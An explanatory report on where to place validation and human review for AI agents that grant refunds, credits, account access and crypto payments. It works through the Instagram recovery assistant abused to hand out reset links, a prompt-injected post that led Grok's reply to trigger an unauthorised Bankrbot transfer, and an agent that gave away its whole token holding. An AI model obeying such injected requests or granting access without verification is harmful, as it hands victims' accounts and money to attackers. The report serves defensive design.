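# Human review and output validation for AI agents that grant benefits to users

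## How an AI agent grants a benefit and where a check can be placed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can change records or move money. Organisations use such agents for tasks that clerks once handled, such as refunding a purchase, unlocking an account, marking an essay or renewing a prescription. An action that gives the user something of value is a grant. The two main checks against mistaken grants are output validation and human review. Output validation is an automated test of a proposed grant before it takes effect. In human review, a person looks at the grant before or after it takes effect. How much either check catches depends on when in the process it happens.

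### One grant from request to effect

In a hypothetical example, a customer of a meal-delivery service writes in the app that dinner came more than an hour late and asks for compensation. The order cost $40. Company policy gives a credit of half the price for any delivery more than an hour late, so the correct credit is $20.

Software around the model gathers the message, the order history and the policy, and passes them to the model as one long text. The model reads the text and writes a tool call, which is a structured request for software to act. The tool call names the tool for issuing credits and fills in three fields: the customer's account, the amount of $20 and the reason, "late delivery". No money has moved yet. An ordinary program then runs the tool call and adds a line to the company's ledger. The app shows the customer a $20 balance, which the customer spends the next evening.

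Most checks run after the model proposes an action and before a program carries it out. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells agent controls that work this way, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The model only proposes actions, and a separate policy engine accepts or rejects them.

The outcome can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful grant gives a benefit to someone not entitled to it, such as $20 for a meal that came on time, or gives too much, such as $200 instead of $20. A wrongful refusal withholds a benefit from someone entitled to it, or gives too little. A simple misreading by the model can cause either error.

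An agent can also be manipulated into granting a benefit wrongly. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, someone could hide an instruction to issue the maximum credit in an attached receipt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says language models have this weakness because they predict the next piece of text and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it may never be completely fixed.

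### Five places for a check

The earliest check, on identity and eligibility, runs before the model acts. Ordinary software confirms that the customer has logged in, that the order exists and belongs to this account, and that nobody has already claimed for it. This stops impostors and duplicate claims, provided the software takes the customer's identity from the login and not from the conversation, where anyone can type any name. David C passes on a related principle from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a customer's complaint could then access only that customer's account. An eligibility check cannot establish whether the claim itself is true, though, since a real customer with a real order may report a late dinner that came on time.

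The next check is a hard limit, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that no conversation with the model can change. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one way to build it, in which a gateway intercepts each tool call and tests it against written rules before the tool can run. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language for writing those rules, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The engine refuses any call that no rule expressly permits, so a $50,000 refund would fail even if a manipulative message led the model to propose it. However, the example rule as written permits only amounts under 500, so the engine would also wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500, and the model could not correct the error.

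A hard limit does not block amounts below it. A $499 refund to someone with no claim goes through, and so do the nine that follow, because the Cedar language evaluates one request at a time, according to InfoQ. A newer AWS language called Dogwood can take earlier actions into account. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows a rule that blocks transfers once the total over five minutes reaches 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 succeed and the third fails. The guide warns, however, that such counts cover a single session, and that a determined caller can reset them by starting a new one. A running total meant to withstand cheating should therefore be tied to something harder to replace, such as the account or the bank card. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting limits of this kind, including an overall budget cap, because actions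 that look harmless individually can do damage together. They add that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do.

A validator checks whether the proposed value is right for the particular case. In the invented example, a program looks up the delivery time and the price, calculates $20 from the policy and compares that with the model's figure. This catches a misplaced decimal point, a wrong account or a reason that the order record contradicts. One of the rules AWS gives permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup in the same session returned, which blocks transfers to account numbers the model made up. A validator can also flag amounts that are unusual compared with past ones, but this produces some false alarms, in which a correct grant is flagged as suspect.

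Validation needs a source of truth other than the model. A program can check a complaint about a late delivery against a timestamp, but cold food leaves no record to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should decide how far to automate the work of AI models. One is whether a test exists that is independent of the acting model. Fixed rules and formal proofs score highest on this property. If the tester is itself a trained model, the paper recommends measuring its independence first. That caution is sensible for grants, since a second language model that reads the same complaint may be fooled by the same hidden instruction.

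A checkpoint stops the process until a person decides. A reviewer can weigh things that no rule covers, such as a photograph that has appeared in other complaints or a storm that the policy's writers did not foresee. But reviewers base their decisions on what the screen shows them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends showing them the action in plain language, the agent's reason for it and how easily someone could undo it. It also recommends letting reviewers change the details as well as approve or reject the action. If the agent writes the summary, reviewers also need the original complaint and the order record, because a manipulated agent will write a misleading summary.

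Sending every case to a person delays correct grants as well as wrong ones. It also causes approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. The usual solution is escalation, which means sending only selected cases to a person. The system also needs a rule for what happens when no reviewer replies. In a sample program that Roitman published, the agent skips the action if no one approves it within five minutes. That default is safe for sending an email, but it wrongly refuses a customer who has a valid claim to $20.

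The last check comes after the grant has taken effect. People review a random selection of completed grants, called an audit sample. This doesn't delay any grants, and it gives an estimate of the error rate across all of them, including those that passed every earlier check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures mistakes in state benefits this way. For DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), a specialist team checked a sample of claims. The department used the results to estimate that it had overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2 percent of spending, in the financial year ending 2026. A random sample also provides a baseline for judging more sophisticated ways of choosing cases. According to the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, the department found a machine-learning model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

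Auditing a sample of grants does not prevent wrongful ones, and those outside the sample remain in place. Overpayments that are found must still be recovered, and DWP puts the year's recoveries at about £1.2 billion. Reversal is easier if someone has prepared for it. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC advises using a fixed script for critical steps, which can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact operation needed to restore it.

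### Why overpayments stay quiet

A customer who should get $20 will notice and write again if they get nothing, but has little reason to write if they get $200. *Groceries delivered by mistake* (Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv, 2025) tested how people behave after a windfall. With the permission of a supermarket in Tel Aviv, the researchers added a jar of coffee worth about $10 to home deliveries and counted who called to report it. Of the 622 customers, all women, 517 did not. Among those who had chosen their groceries in the shop, 49 percent reported the jar, compared with 9.9 percent of those who had ordered through the app. Customers chose how to order, so the app may not have caused the difference, but dealing with an AI agent is closer to using an app than to facing a shopkeeper.

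In other experiments, many customers also kept what they were given by mistake, though the share varied widely. Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013), in *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*, found that 128 of 192 customers kept the extra money, whereas Tobol and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 63.5 percent returned it. Some of the supermarket customers who said nothing may not have noticed the jar. The supermarket study also did not measure how many people complain when an item is missing, for comparison. The delivery manager would not allow that test because he feared it would harm the shop's reputation, which suggests that he expected customers to complain.

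People do not reliably report large overpayments either. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com once paid a customer about AU$10 million instead of an AU$100 refund because someone had entered an account number in the payment field. The company discovered the error seven months later, in an end-of-year audit, according to Blockworks' *Crypto.com Sues User After Refunding $10M Instead of $100*.

Wrongful refusals can also stay hidden when people do not know what they are entitled to. DWP describes state pensions that were too low because National Insurance records lacked years spent caring for others. The government had to set up an exercise to find the people affected and invite them to apply. Still, complaints are a better guide to refusals than to overpayments. A company that tunes its agent to reduce complaints will tend to make it more generous, which will increase wrongful grants.

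Losses grow when an excessive grant goes unnoticed and is repeated. A customer who finds wording that turns $20 into $200 can use it again next week and pass it on to friends, whose requests go to the same model. David C advises logging failed tool calls, which a log of completed grants would miss, and responding to them, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures may expose it early.

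### Act, notify or wait

Running every check on every grant is impractical, so designers commonly sort actions into three tiers. In Roitman's version, the agent carries out low-risk, routine and reversible actions immediately and logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies a person, who has a short time (30 seconds in his example) to cancel before the action becomes final. For high-risk, costly or irreversible actions, it stops and waits for approval.

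His rule is meant for an agent that works for the person supervising it, so it needs one change for grants. A user who receives a credit has no reason to cancel it, so the notice has to go to someone on the paying side. He also suggests that the system could learn its thresholds from the supervisor's behaviour and stop asking about actions they always approve. This is risky for grants, because a reviewer who approves everything may have stopped reading the requests.

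The tiers depend on the size of the possible harm and on reversibility. The harm can be larger than the amount in the tool call, because a way to get an undeserved $20 credit may lead to large losses once many people know it. Some grants, such as access to an account, have no price. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions that considers whether an action reaches beyond the user's own objects and whether it gives another party standing access, which is the main concern when an agent lets someone into an account.

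The same paper calls an action reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this as the most important property of all, because an error that can be reversed takes only some time and effort to correct. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. For example, a bank transfer is equally hard to recall whether or not a manager approved it.

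The company can cancel the $20 with one more ledger entry while it sits unspent, but once the customer has eaten the second dinner, that entry only records a debt. Both situations arose in February 2026 at the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb, through a human error that involved no AI agent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) reports that the exchange credited 249 users with 620,000 bitcoin instead of small cash prizes, and took back 618,212 before anyone could sell or move them. Recipients had already sold or transferred the other 1,788. Bithumb recovered most of those, but about 126, worth roughly $8.9 million, were still missing days later. In November it was still in court, having won three suits against recipients with another pending, according to 홍 (2026), in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*. The Crypto.com refund had gone toward a house in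 Melbourne, according to Hearing (2022), in *Crypto firm fronted by Matt Damon accidentally transferred $10.5m to a woman*.

Whether a company can reverse a grant depends on how much time has passed as well as on the type of grant. The company can gain time by holding a credit as pending for an hour or a day before the customer can spend it. The hold helps only if a person or program reviews the grant in the meantime, and it makes honest customers wait.

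The system also needs a way to assign each grant to a tier. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents that browse the web and write code, uses a language model for this. The model receives the proposed action and the history so far, and answers yes or no on whether a person must approve, with instructions to answer yes when unsure. A model can take context into account, but the history may contain the text that misled the agent. Roitman's sample program instead uses a fixed list of tools that always need approval. No message can alter the list, but it treats a $5 credit and a $5,000 credit the same because both go through the same tool. For grants of money, a rule based on the amount avoids both problems. It can work like the AWS refund rule, except that it holds the grant for a person to review instead of refusing it.

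## Account access: the Instagram recovery assistant

Account access has no dollar amount for a rule to cap, so the checks on it have to establish who is asking. In the spring of 2026, such a check failed in an AI tool that Meta used to let locked-out people back into their Instagram accounts. For about six weeks, outsiders got the tool to send them password reset links for other people's accounts. Meta said 20,225 people were affected.

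### A tool for people who could not reach anyone

Users had complained for years that Meta gave them no help when they lost an account. Engadget's *How small claims court became Meta's customer service hotline* describes people who sued the company, hired hackers or bought one of its virtual-reality headsets to get access to the support staff for headset owners. Forty-one state attorneys general jointly wrote to Meta, objecting that they were having to do its customer service. In *Isgur v. Meta*, a proposed class action, a San Diego woman sought damages and restored access for herself and other Facebook users in her position.

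Meta conceded in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations". It was testing an AI support assistant, and it had improved its recognition of users' familiar devices and locations and added an optional selfie video to verify identity. In March 2026 Meta launched the assistant widely (Meta, 2026), promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically responding in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords, and Meta had begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

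### What Meta disclosed

The fullest official account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. In it, Meta calls the recovery tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to an email address. Software should then have rejected the request if that address did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug, the system sent the link even to addresses that had never belonged to the account. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

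An intruder could then see the owner's private messages, date of birth, contact details and connected accounts. Meta wrote that it did not know what information, if any, intruders had looked at.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) includes a form from Meta's lawyer that dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The form puts the total number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 in Maine.

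In its letter, Meta calls its count of 37 Nebraska users an upper bound, because some of them may have reset their own passwords. It counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the national total of 20,225. That total is an upper bound only on takeovers, because it excludes accounts where an outsider reset the password but failed at the second factor. Those resets were also wrongful grants, so the number of wrongful grants may have been higher than 20,225.

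### Where press reports differ

Reporters described attackers adding a new email address to the account, a step missing from Meta's letter, which refers only to a reset link sent to the wrong address. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, recounted a video that the attackers had posted on the messaging app Telegram. The attacker in the video used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home town, then asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. Entering the code brought up a prompt to reset the password, according to Straight Arrow News' *Obama’s White House Instagram account among thousands exposed in hack*. TechCrunch verified that a code had reached a mailbox under an attacker's control, as IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) reports.

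The difference matters for the repair because, if the assistant could attach a new address to an account, it would not be enough to send reset links only to addresses on the account. An attacker could add an address first and then pass that check, so changes to contact details would need their own check. Meta's product page for the assistant lists changing contact information as a feature available on Facebook and coming later to Instagram. Both versions may also describe the same events, since a chatbot can reply that it has linked an address when the software behind it has only sent a message there.

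Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cited security researchers who believed the method worked even on accounts that had it. Meta contradicted this in its letter, as did the attackers, who said on Telegram that they had failed against every such account. The attackers had more reason to exaggerate their success than to play it down, so their statement lends some support to Meta's claim.

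The best-known account affected was a dormant one belonging to the Obama White House. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). The same article cites reports that users were still losing accounts on 2 June, a day after Meta declared the problem fixed.

### A bug or a bad decision

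Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". By this account, the language model understood requests and passed them on, but ordinary software failed to reject a bad one. The same bug behind a web form would have given the same people access.

Critics blame the decision to let a chatbot complete an account recovery. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Willison (2026) objects to a support bot that can hand over an account in a single exchange.

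Willison thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection, though some experts told Reuters that it was a form of it. The reported facts support Willison. The attackers openly asked for something the tool existed to provide. They did not hide an instruction in other material, as happened with the token transfers triggered by a public post, which the next section covers. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) also notes that the attackers did nothing notable apart from using a VPN. A model that resisted every known manipulation might still have sent the links, because an impostor's request looks much like an owner's in the conversation.

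Meta and its critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. The access control that Westnedge found missing is largely the comparison that Meta admits did not work. They still disagree about whether that comparison is part of the tool. Meta's lawyer treats it as separate, which describes the code fairly but is a poor basis for deciding that a system is ready to launch, because an agent that can grant access needs to be tested together with the software that restrains it. A single test request for a link to an unknown address would probably have exposed the bug, and Meta did not explain in its letter why testing missed it.

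### Which checks would have stopped it

A working check that the supplied address matched the one on file would have stopped the attack as Meta describes it. Ordinary software should enforce that check as a hard limit. A safer design leaves the address out of the tool call. The model specifies only the account, and the software looks up the address on file and sends the link there. An attacker then can't supply an address, and the design doesn't depend on a comparison that could fail. If the account has several addresses, the user can choose from a partly masked list, which also avoids refusing an owner who mistypes an address.

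However, a strict match turns away many of the people who most need help. Someone who has lost access to an old mailbox cannot receive a link there. If a hijacker has already replaced the address on the account, the link goes to the hijacker. Meta's letter refers to addresses "not previously associated" with the account, which suggests that the company meant to accept an owner's earlier addresses. That would help victims of hijacking, but it would also admit anyone who now controls a mailbox the owner has abandoned. People with no usable address need another way to prove who they are, such as the selfie video.

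Location is too weak a signal to establish that someone owns an account. According to Engadget, the assistant seems to have relied on it, and a VPN was enough to fake it. In March, Meta had given an example in which its AI prevented a takeover by combining three signs: access from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's home town avoids the first sign.

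Notifying the existing owner can protect an account without requiring the system to recognise an impostor. When someone asks to use a new address, the software sends a notice to every address and phone number already on the account. It then waits, perhaps for 48 hours, before sending any link, and the owner can cancel the request with one tap. Notice is much less effective without the wait. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, had received several reset requests, according to Reuters, but someone still changed her password.

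A waiting period would probably have protected many owners' accounts if they read their messages, but not dormant accounts whose mailboxes nobody opens. It would also make the victim of a hijacking wait two days while the hijacker kept using the account. A hijacker who controlled the address on file could cancel the victim's request. A cancellation should therefore send the case to a person instead of ending it, and a lack of reply from the old address should not be enough to release a valuable account. Meta could limit the delay to requests that involve a new address, so that people who still have their old mailbox get in at once.

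Blocking changes to a recovered account's username and contact details for two weeks would also help, because many of the attackers wanted short usernames to resell. They claimed the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. The block would give the rightful owner time to object before a buyer took over, but it would not protect private messages, which an intruder can read immediately.

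According to both Meta and the attackers, two-factor authentication stopped the logins, but only for people who had turned it on. It took effect after the wrongful grant, once the link had gone out and the password had changed. The bug did not affect it because it did not depend on the email comparison. That independence is lost if a recovery assistant can also switch off the second factor on request, for example to help users who have lost their phones, because an attacker can make the same request.

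A human reviewer would have had good reason to refuse the request if the review screen showed that the requested address had never appeared on the account, but not if it showed only a polite conversation and a plausible location. The Next Web is too confident in arguing that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity before making such a change. According to the same article, thieves used to obtain usernames by bribing telecom employees to transfer a victim's phone number. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access.

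People are less likely than a faulty program to keep repeating the same mistake. An employee who has approved nine similar requests may become suspicious at the tenth, and a colleague may refuse the first. Meta's software repeated its mistake within seconds, at any hour, for anyone who found the flaw.

Human reviewers could have handled the volume if they had received only the doubtful cases. Spread evenly over 44 days, 20,225 takeovers come to about 460 a day. Assuming, for illustration, that each review took five minutes, those cases would occupy about five full-time reviewers. Genuine requests from new addresses would add to that workload. Sending every forgotten-password request to a person would bring back the queues that the assistant was supposed to end. In its March announcement, Meta had said that people would keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against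 disabled accounts. A request to give an unknown email address control of an account seems at least as risky.

### What the totals could have shown

Any of these checks may fail, but a company that grants access thousands of times a day can also look for patterns across all the grants. Meta has not published how it monitors account recovery, so the signals below are inferences from what Meta and the press have disclosed. Meta may have tracked some of these signals and failed to act on them.

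The most useful figure would have been the share of reset links that went to addresses never before tied to the account. According to Meta, the system should have rejected every such request, so any share above zero meant that something had broken. A program could calculate the share each day by comparing the log of sent links with the history of addresses on each account. It should not reuse the recovery tool's comparison code, which may contain the bug. It should also use each account's addresses as they stood before the request. Otherwise it would treat an address that an attacker had just added as familiar.

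A company that deliberately allows some links to go to new addresses can still notice a jump in their number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool sends 10,000 links a day and 200 of them properly go to new addresses. Chance alone would typically vary that count by about 14 either way. Another 460 would more than triple the count, and an extra 50 would be over three times the usual variation. Real traffic also changes with weekends and holidays, so a small rise might take several days to stand out. The abuse may have started well below the average of 460 a day and surged at the end of May, when instructions were circulating widely.

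A random audit could also have found it. With 460 wrongful links among 10,460, a random sample of 100 has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Like a reviewer at a checkpoint, the auditors would need to see the address history.

Other patterns could have served as warnings even if nobody compared addresses. One mailbox might receive links for several unrelated accounts. Recoveries might cluster among short usernames, or among accounts that had been silent for years. An unusual number of people might reset a password and then fail at the second factor, which a genuine owner can normally pass. A second recovery request soon after the first would be an especially strong sign, because an owner who has just lost an account will try to get it back. This signal requires a way for owners to object, but people who had lost accounts said they could not take their problem to a human,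 according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

Success rates and user feedback would not have helped detect the abuse. Meta reported in December 2025 that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent in relative terms in the US and Canada. In March it added that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were positive. Both reports predate the known abuse, but a hijacker who gets in through a reset link would also count as a successful recovery. A company therefore needs to count the recoveries that owners later dispute.

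Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels that same day, but Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed it since March. Meta has not said what alerted it, but the timing suggests that it learned of the abuse through publicity rather than routine monitoring.

### Repairs and developments since June

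Meta disabled the tool on the day of the discovery and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the faulty path. It put the potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required users to authenticate again, and told the owners to reset their passwords. These steps revoked the intruders' access but could not undo any reading of private messages. According to the Maine form, Meta notified users on 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery. The Next Web reported that some had received warnings of suspicious activity earlier.

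In the letter, Meta promised to fix the comparison before relaunching the tool, so that the comparison runs before any reset begins. It also promised to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. It did not commit to a waiting period or human review.

It is unclear whether the tool has returned. In late November 2026, Meta's product page still advertised help with regaining access to an account, but the wording closely follows the March announcement and may be old. Meta has meanwhile extended AI support to outside software developers. In August, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) announced that an AI assistant had become their primary support path, including for account setup and permissions.

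The breach appears not to have led to a lawsuit or regulatory penalty by early December 2026. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* (2026) seeks clients but does not describe a filed case.

People locked out of their accounts have continued to complain. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* reports that Meta closed Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of her photographs and messages. Ault paid for faster service but still reached only a chatbot. Minutes after she appealed, she received a reply that her case was closed and she could not appeal again.

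## Payments: oversized and unauthorised token transfers

Because a payment has an amount, software can test it in ways that it cannot test an account recovery. Two AI agents made large wrongful payments in 2026. In February, an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger over a thousand times what the stranger had asked for, by the higher estimates. In May, a payment bot called Bankrbot made a transfer that nobody entitled to spend the money had ordered. Both sent cryptocurrency tokens, which are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger where no bank can cancel a completed transfer.

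### A gift of 4 SOL that emptied a wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde as a personal experiment and gave it a wallet with $50,000 and an account on the social network X. A stranger created a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly for fun, in the agent's name and gave the agent about 5 percent of the supply. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says the agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged from it on X. One of them asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of the memecoin and then sent that person its entire holding, some 52.4 million tokens.

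Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 52,439,000 tokens when it should have sent 52,439, which looks like a slip of three decimal places. Pash instead blames lost memory. The agent's session had crashed hours earlier because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, and he had to start a new one. When a conversation grows too long, the software normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file before condensing the older messages, but the crash prevented this. The agent then read its old conversations and picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but it had no record of the tokens it already owned. It checked its balance only after the purchase and assumed it had just bought everything there.

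Pash's explanation is more convincing. An agent that mistakes its whole balance for the tokens it bought will always send everything, whereas a decimal error would have sent the exact balance only if the wallet happened to hold a thousand times the intended gift. Pash could also read the agent's records, while Sikder relied on other news reports. Pash first suspected prompt injection but then ruled it out.

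Estimates of the loss vary even more. Sikder values the tokens at roughly $250,000, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000 and Pash at about $450,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth, because few people were buying. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, which would have collapsed if anyone had tried to sell them all at once. Publicity about the mistake also increased trading in the token, which earned fees for the agent. According to Pash, the agent's wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, more than it had started with.

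### A payment that nobody had authorised

In March 2025, a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DRB, and the user launched the token through Bankr, a service that carries out trades for people who write to its bot on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's wallet began to collect trading fees (Peaster, 2025, *The Bankr $DRB Surge*).

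On 4 May 2026 an attacker's post on X led Grok to write a public reply, which Bankrbot treated as a payment order. Bankrbot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at about $174,000.

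Under Bankr's rule, whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. The reply came from Grok's account, so it would have passed a check on the sender's identity. But a stranger had prompted the reply, and nobody at xAI managed the wallet. Under the privilege-dropping principle that David C passed on, the reply would have carried only the stranger's authority. The stranger had no right to spend any of Grok's tokens, so even a smaller payment would have been unauthorised.

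Bankr had a similar incident in March 2025, when a user prompted Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) of its fees. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok, and Bankr's developer said that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly, according to ForkLog. The block disappeared when Bankr later rewrote its agent, and Bankr added a stricter one only after the May attack.

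About 80 percent of the money was returned, but no technical control recovered it. A group called the DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return that share only after the token's community had learned his personal details.

### The wrong unit at Bithumb

A person using ordinary software can make an even larger error, as happened at the exchange Bithumb in February 2026. Bithumb meant to pay out prizes totalling 620,000 won, about $420, but an employee entered the figure in bitcoin, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). The wrong unit made the payout about 98 million times too large. The same article describes a similar error in 2018, when an employee of Samsung Securities entered a dividend in shares instead of cash.

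Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that an earlier version of the system had required several approvals, but that an upgrade had left this step out. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) also reports that he conceded the system could, in theory, have credited 10 million bitcoin.

The error also harmed other customers, because some recipients sold the bitcoin immediately and pushed down its price on the exchange. Bithumb paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

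### Checks on a single payment

A payment system can start by checking the type and unit of each value. An amount field should reject an account number. Crypto.com mistakenly refunded AU$10 million because someone entered an account number as the amount. If the approved plan for a promotion is in won, the system should reject an instruction to pay in bitcoin. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) decided in April to require exchanges to automatically block payments that do not match the planned unit and quantity (*Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges*, 2026). A unit check would have stopped Bithumb's payout but not Lobstar Wilde's, because that agent sent the right token in the wrong quantity.

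An absolute cap limits the size of any one payment. Lobstar Wilde's gifts were usually worth a few hundred dollars, and it later paid people $500 each for completing tasks. A cap of $1,000 would have allowed all of these and blocked the transfer, even if the tokens were worth only the $40,000 that the recipient could sell them for. But a cap in dollars needs a current price, and the price of a new memecoin can change several-fold in a day. If the price is missing or out of date, the software should hold the payment.

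A ratio check compares the payment with the amount requested. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was about 1,400 times the request at the OECD's valuation, about 800 times at Sikder's and 125 times by the amount realised. A rule that held any payment above twice the request would have stopped it. The requested amount should come from a form or an order record, since a model that misreads a message could get both figures wrong. Lobstar Wilde received its request in a free-form post, but it had just placed an order for about $300 of tokens. Software could have used that order's receipt to block any transfer of more tokens than the agent had bought.

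Pash suggests checking the balance before and after a transaction. The difference would have shown how many tokens the agent had just bought. He adds that he already knew about this precaution and made the mistake anyway, which is a good reason to build the check into the payment software.

A ratio check does nothing against a person who asks for too much. Bankrbot sent what the order specified, so the ratio was one.

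The last check on a single payment measures its share of the wallet's balance in that token. Lobstar Wilde sent 100 percent of its holding, while $320 worth would have been less than 0.1 percent. The check needs no price because both amounts are in tokens. The limit has to be fairly strict, because even a 1 percent limit would have let about $4,400 through at the OECD's valuation. The check also raises a false alarm if a wallet contains only tokens bought for the gift, since a correct payment then empties it. A share limit slows repeated payments but doesn't stop them. A hundred payments, each 1 percent of the remaining balance, would take 63 percent of the original balance.

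### Totals and reserves

Limits on total payments restrict repeated claims. Suppose a delivery app normally issues $600 of credits an hour, allows each customer $60 a week, and stops for review if the hourly total passes $1,500 (these numbers are invented). Someone who finds a way to get an undeserved $20 credit can take it only three times a week from one account. If they open 50 accounts and claim $20 from each within an hour, the extra $1,000 brings the hourly total to $1,600 and triggers a review. But if they spread the claims over a day, the claims add only about $42 an hour, which the hourly limit doesn't catch.

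Someone can deliberately use up the hourly limit and block honest customers' credits, so holding the excess for review is better than refusing it. A crash like Lobstar Wilde's would reset any count that covers only one session.

Reconciliation compares the amounts recorded in a company's ledger with the assets it actually holds. Bithumb credited customers in its ledger without moving any coins on the blockchain, so it could record bitcoin that did not exist. At the end of September 2025, it held 175 bitcoin of its own and 42,619 for its customers, according to *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* (Jin, 2026). The payout was about 15 times those holdings combined. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that since 2017 a rival exchange, Upbit, has allowed payouts only of coins it holds.

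Such a rule would have blocked the 620,000 bitcoin payout but allowed a mistaken payout of 40,000 bitcoin that belonged to customers. Limiting promotions to the company's own 175 bitcoin would still have put about 17 billion won at risk for a 620,000-won prize. The strictest version would pay prizes from a separate account that contains only the prize money. Bithumb's chief executive admitted that the company had not used a separate account for such payouts.

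Reconciling records after a payment limits the damage if it is done often. The payout took place at around 7 p.m., according to FSC (2026). Bithumb noticed at 7:20 and suspended trading and withdrawals about 15 minutes later. It reconciled its records only once a day, and FSC's inspection found that three of the five major exchanges did the same. FSC now requires exchanges to reconcile every five minutes and to have a kill switch that halts trading automatically when the mismatch is large. These measures could have cut the delay between the payout and the suspension from about half an hour to about five minutes.

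The other two transfers would have passed a reconciliation, since both agents sent tokens that the wallets really held.

### Comparing a payment with earlier ones

Someone has to choose a fixed limit, but a statistical check can calculate one from past payments. The usual check, the z-score, subtracts the average from a payment and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payments vary. One huge payment raises both the average and the standard deviation, which makes that payment look less unusual.

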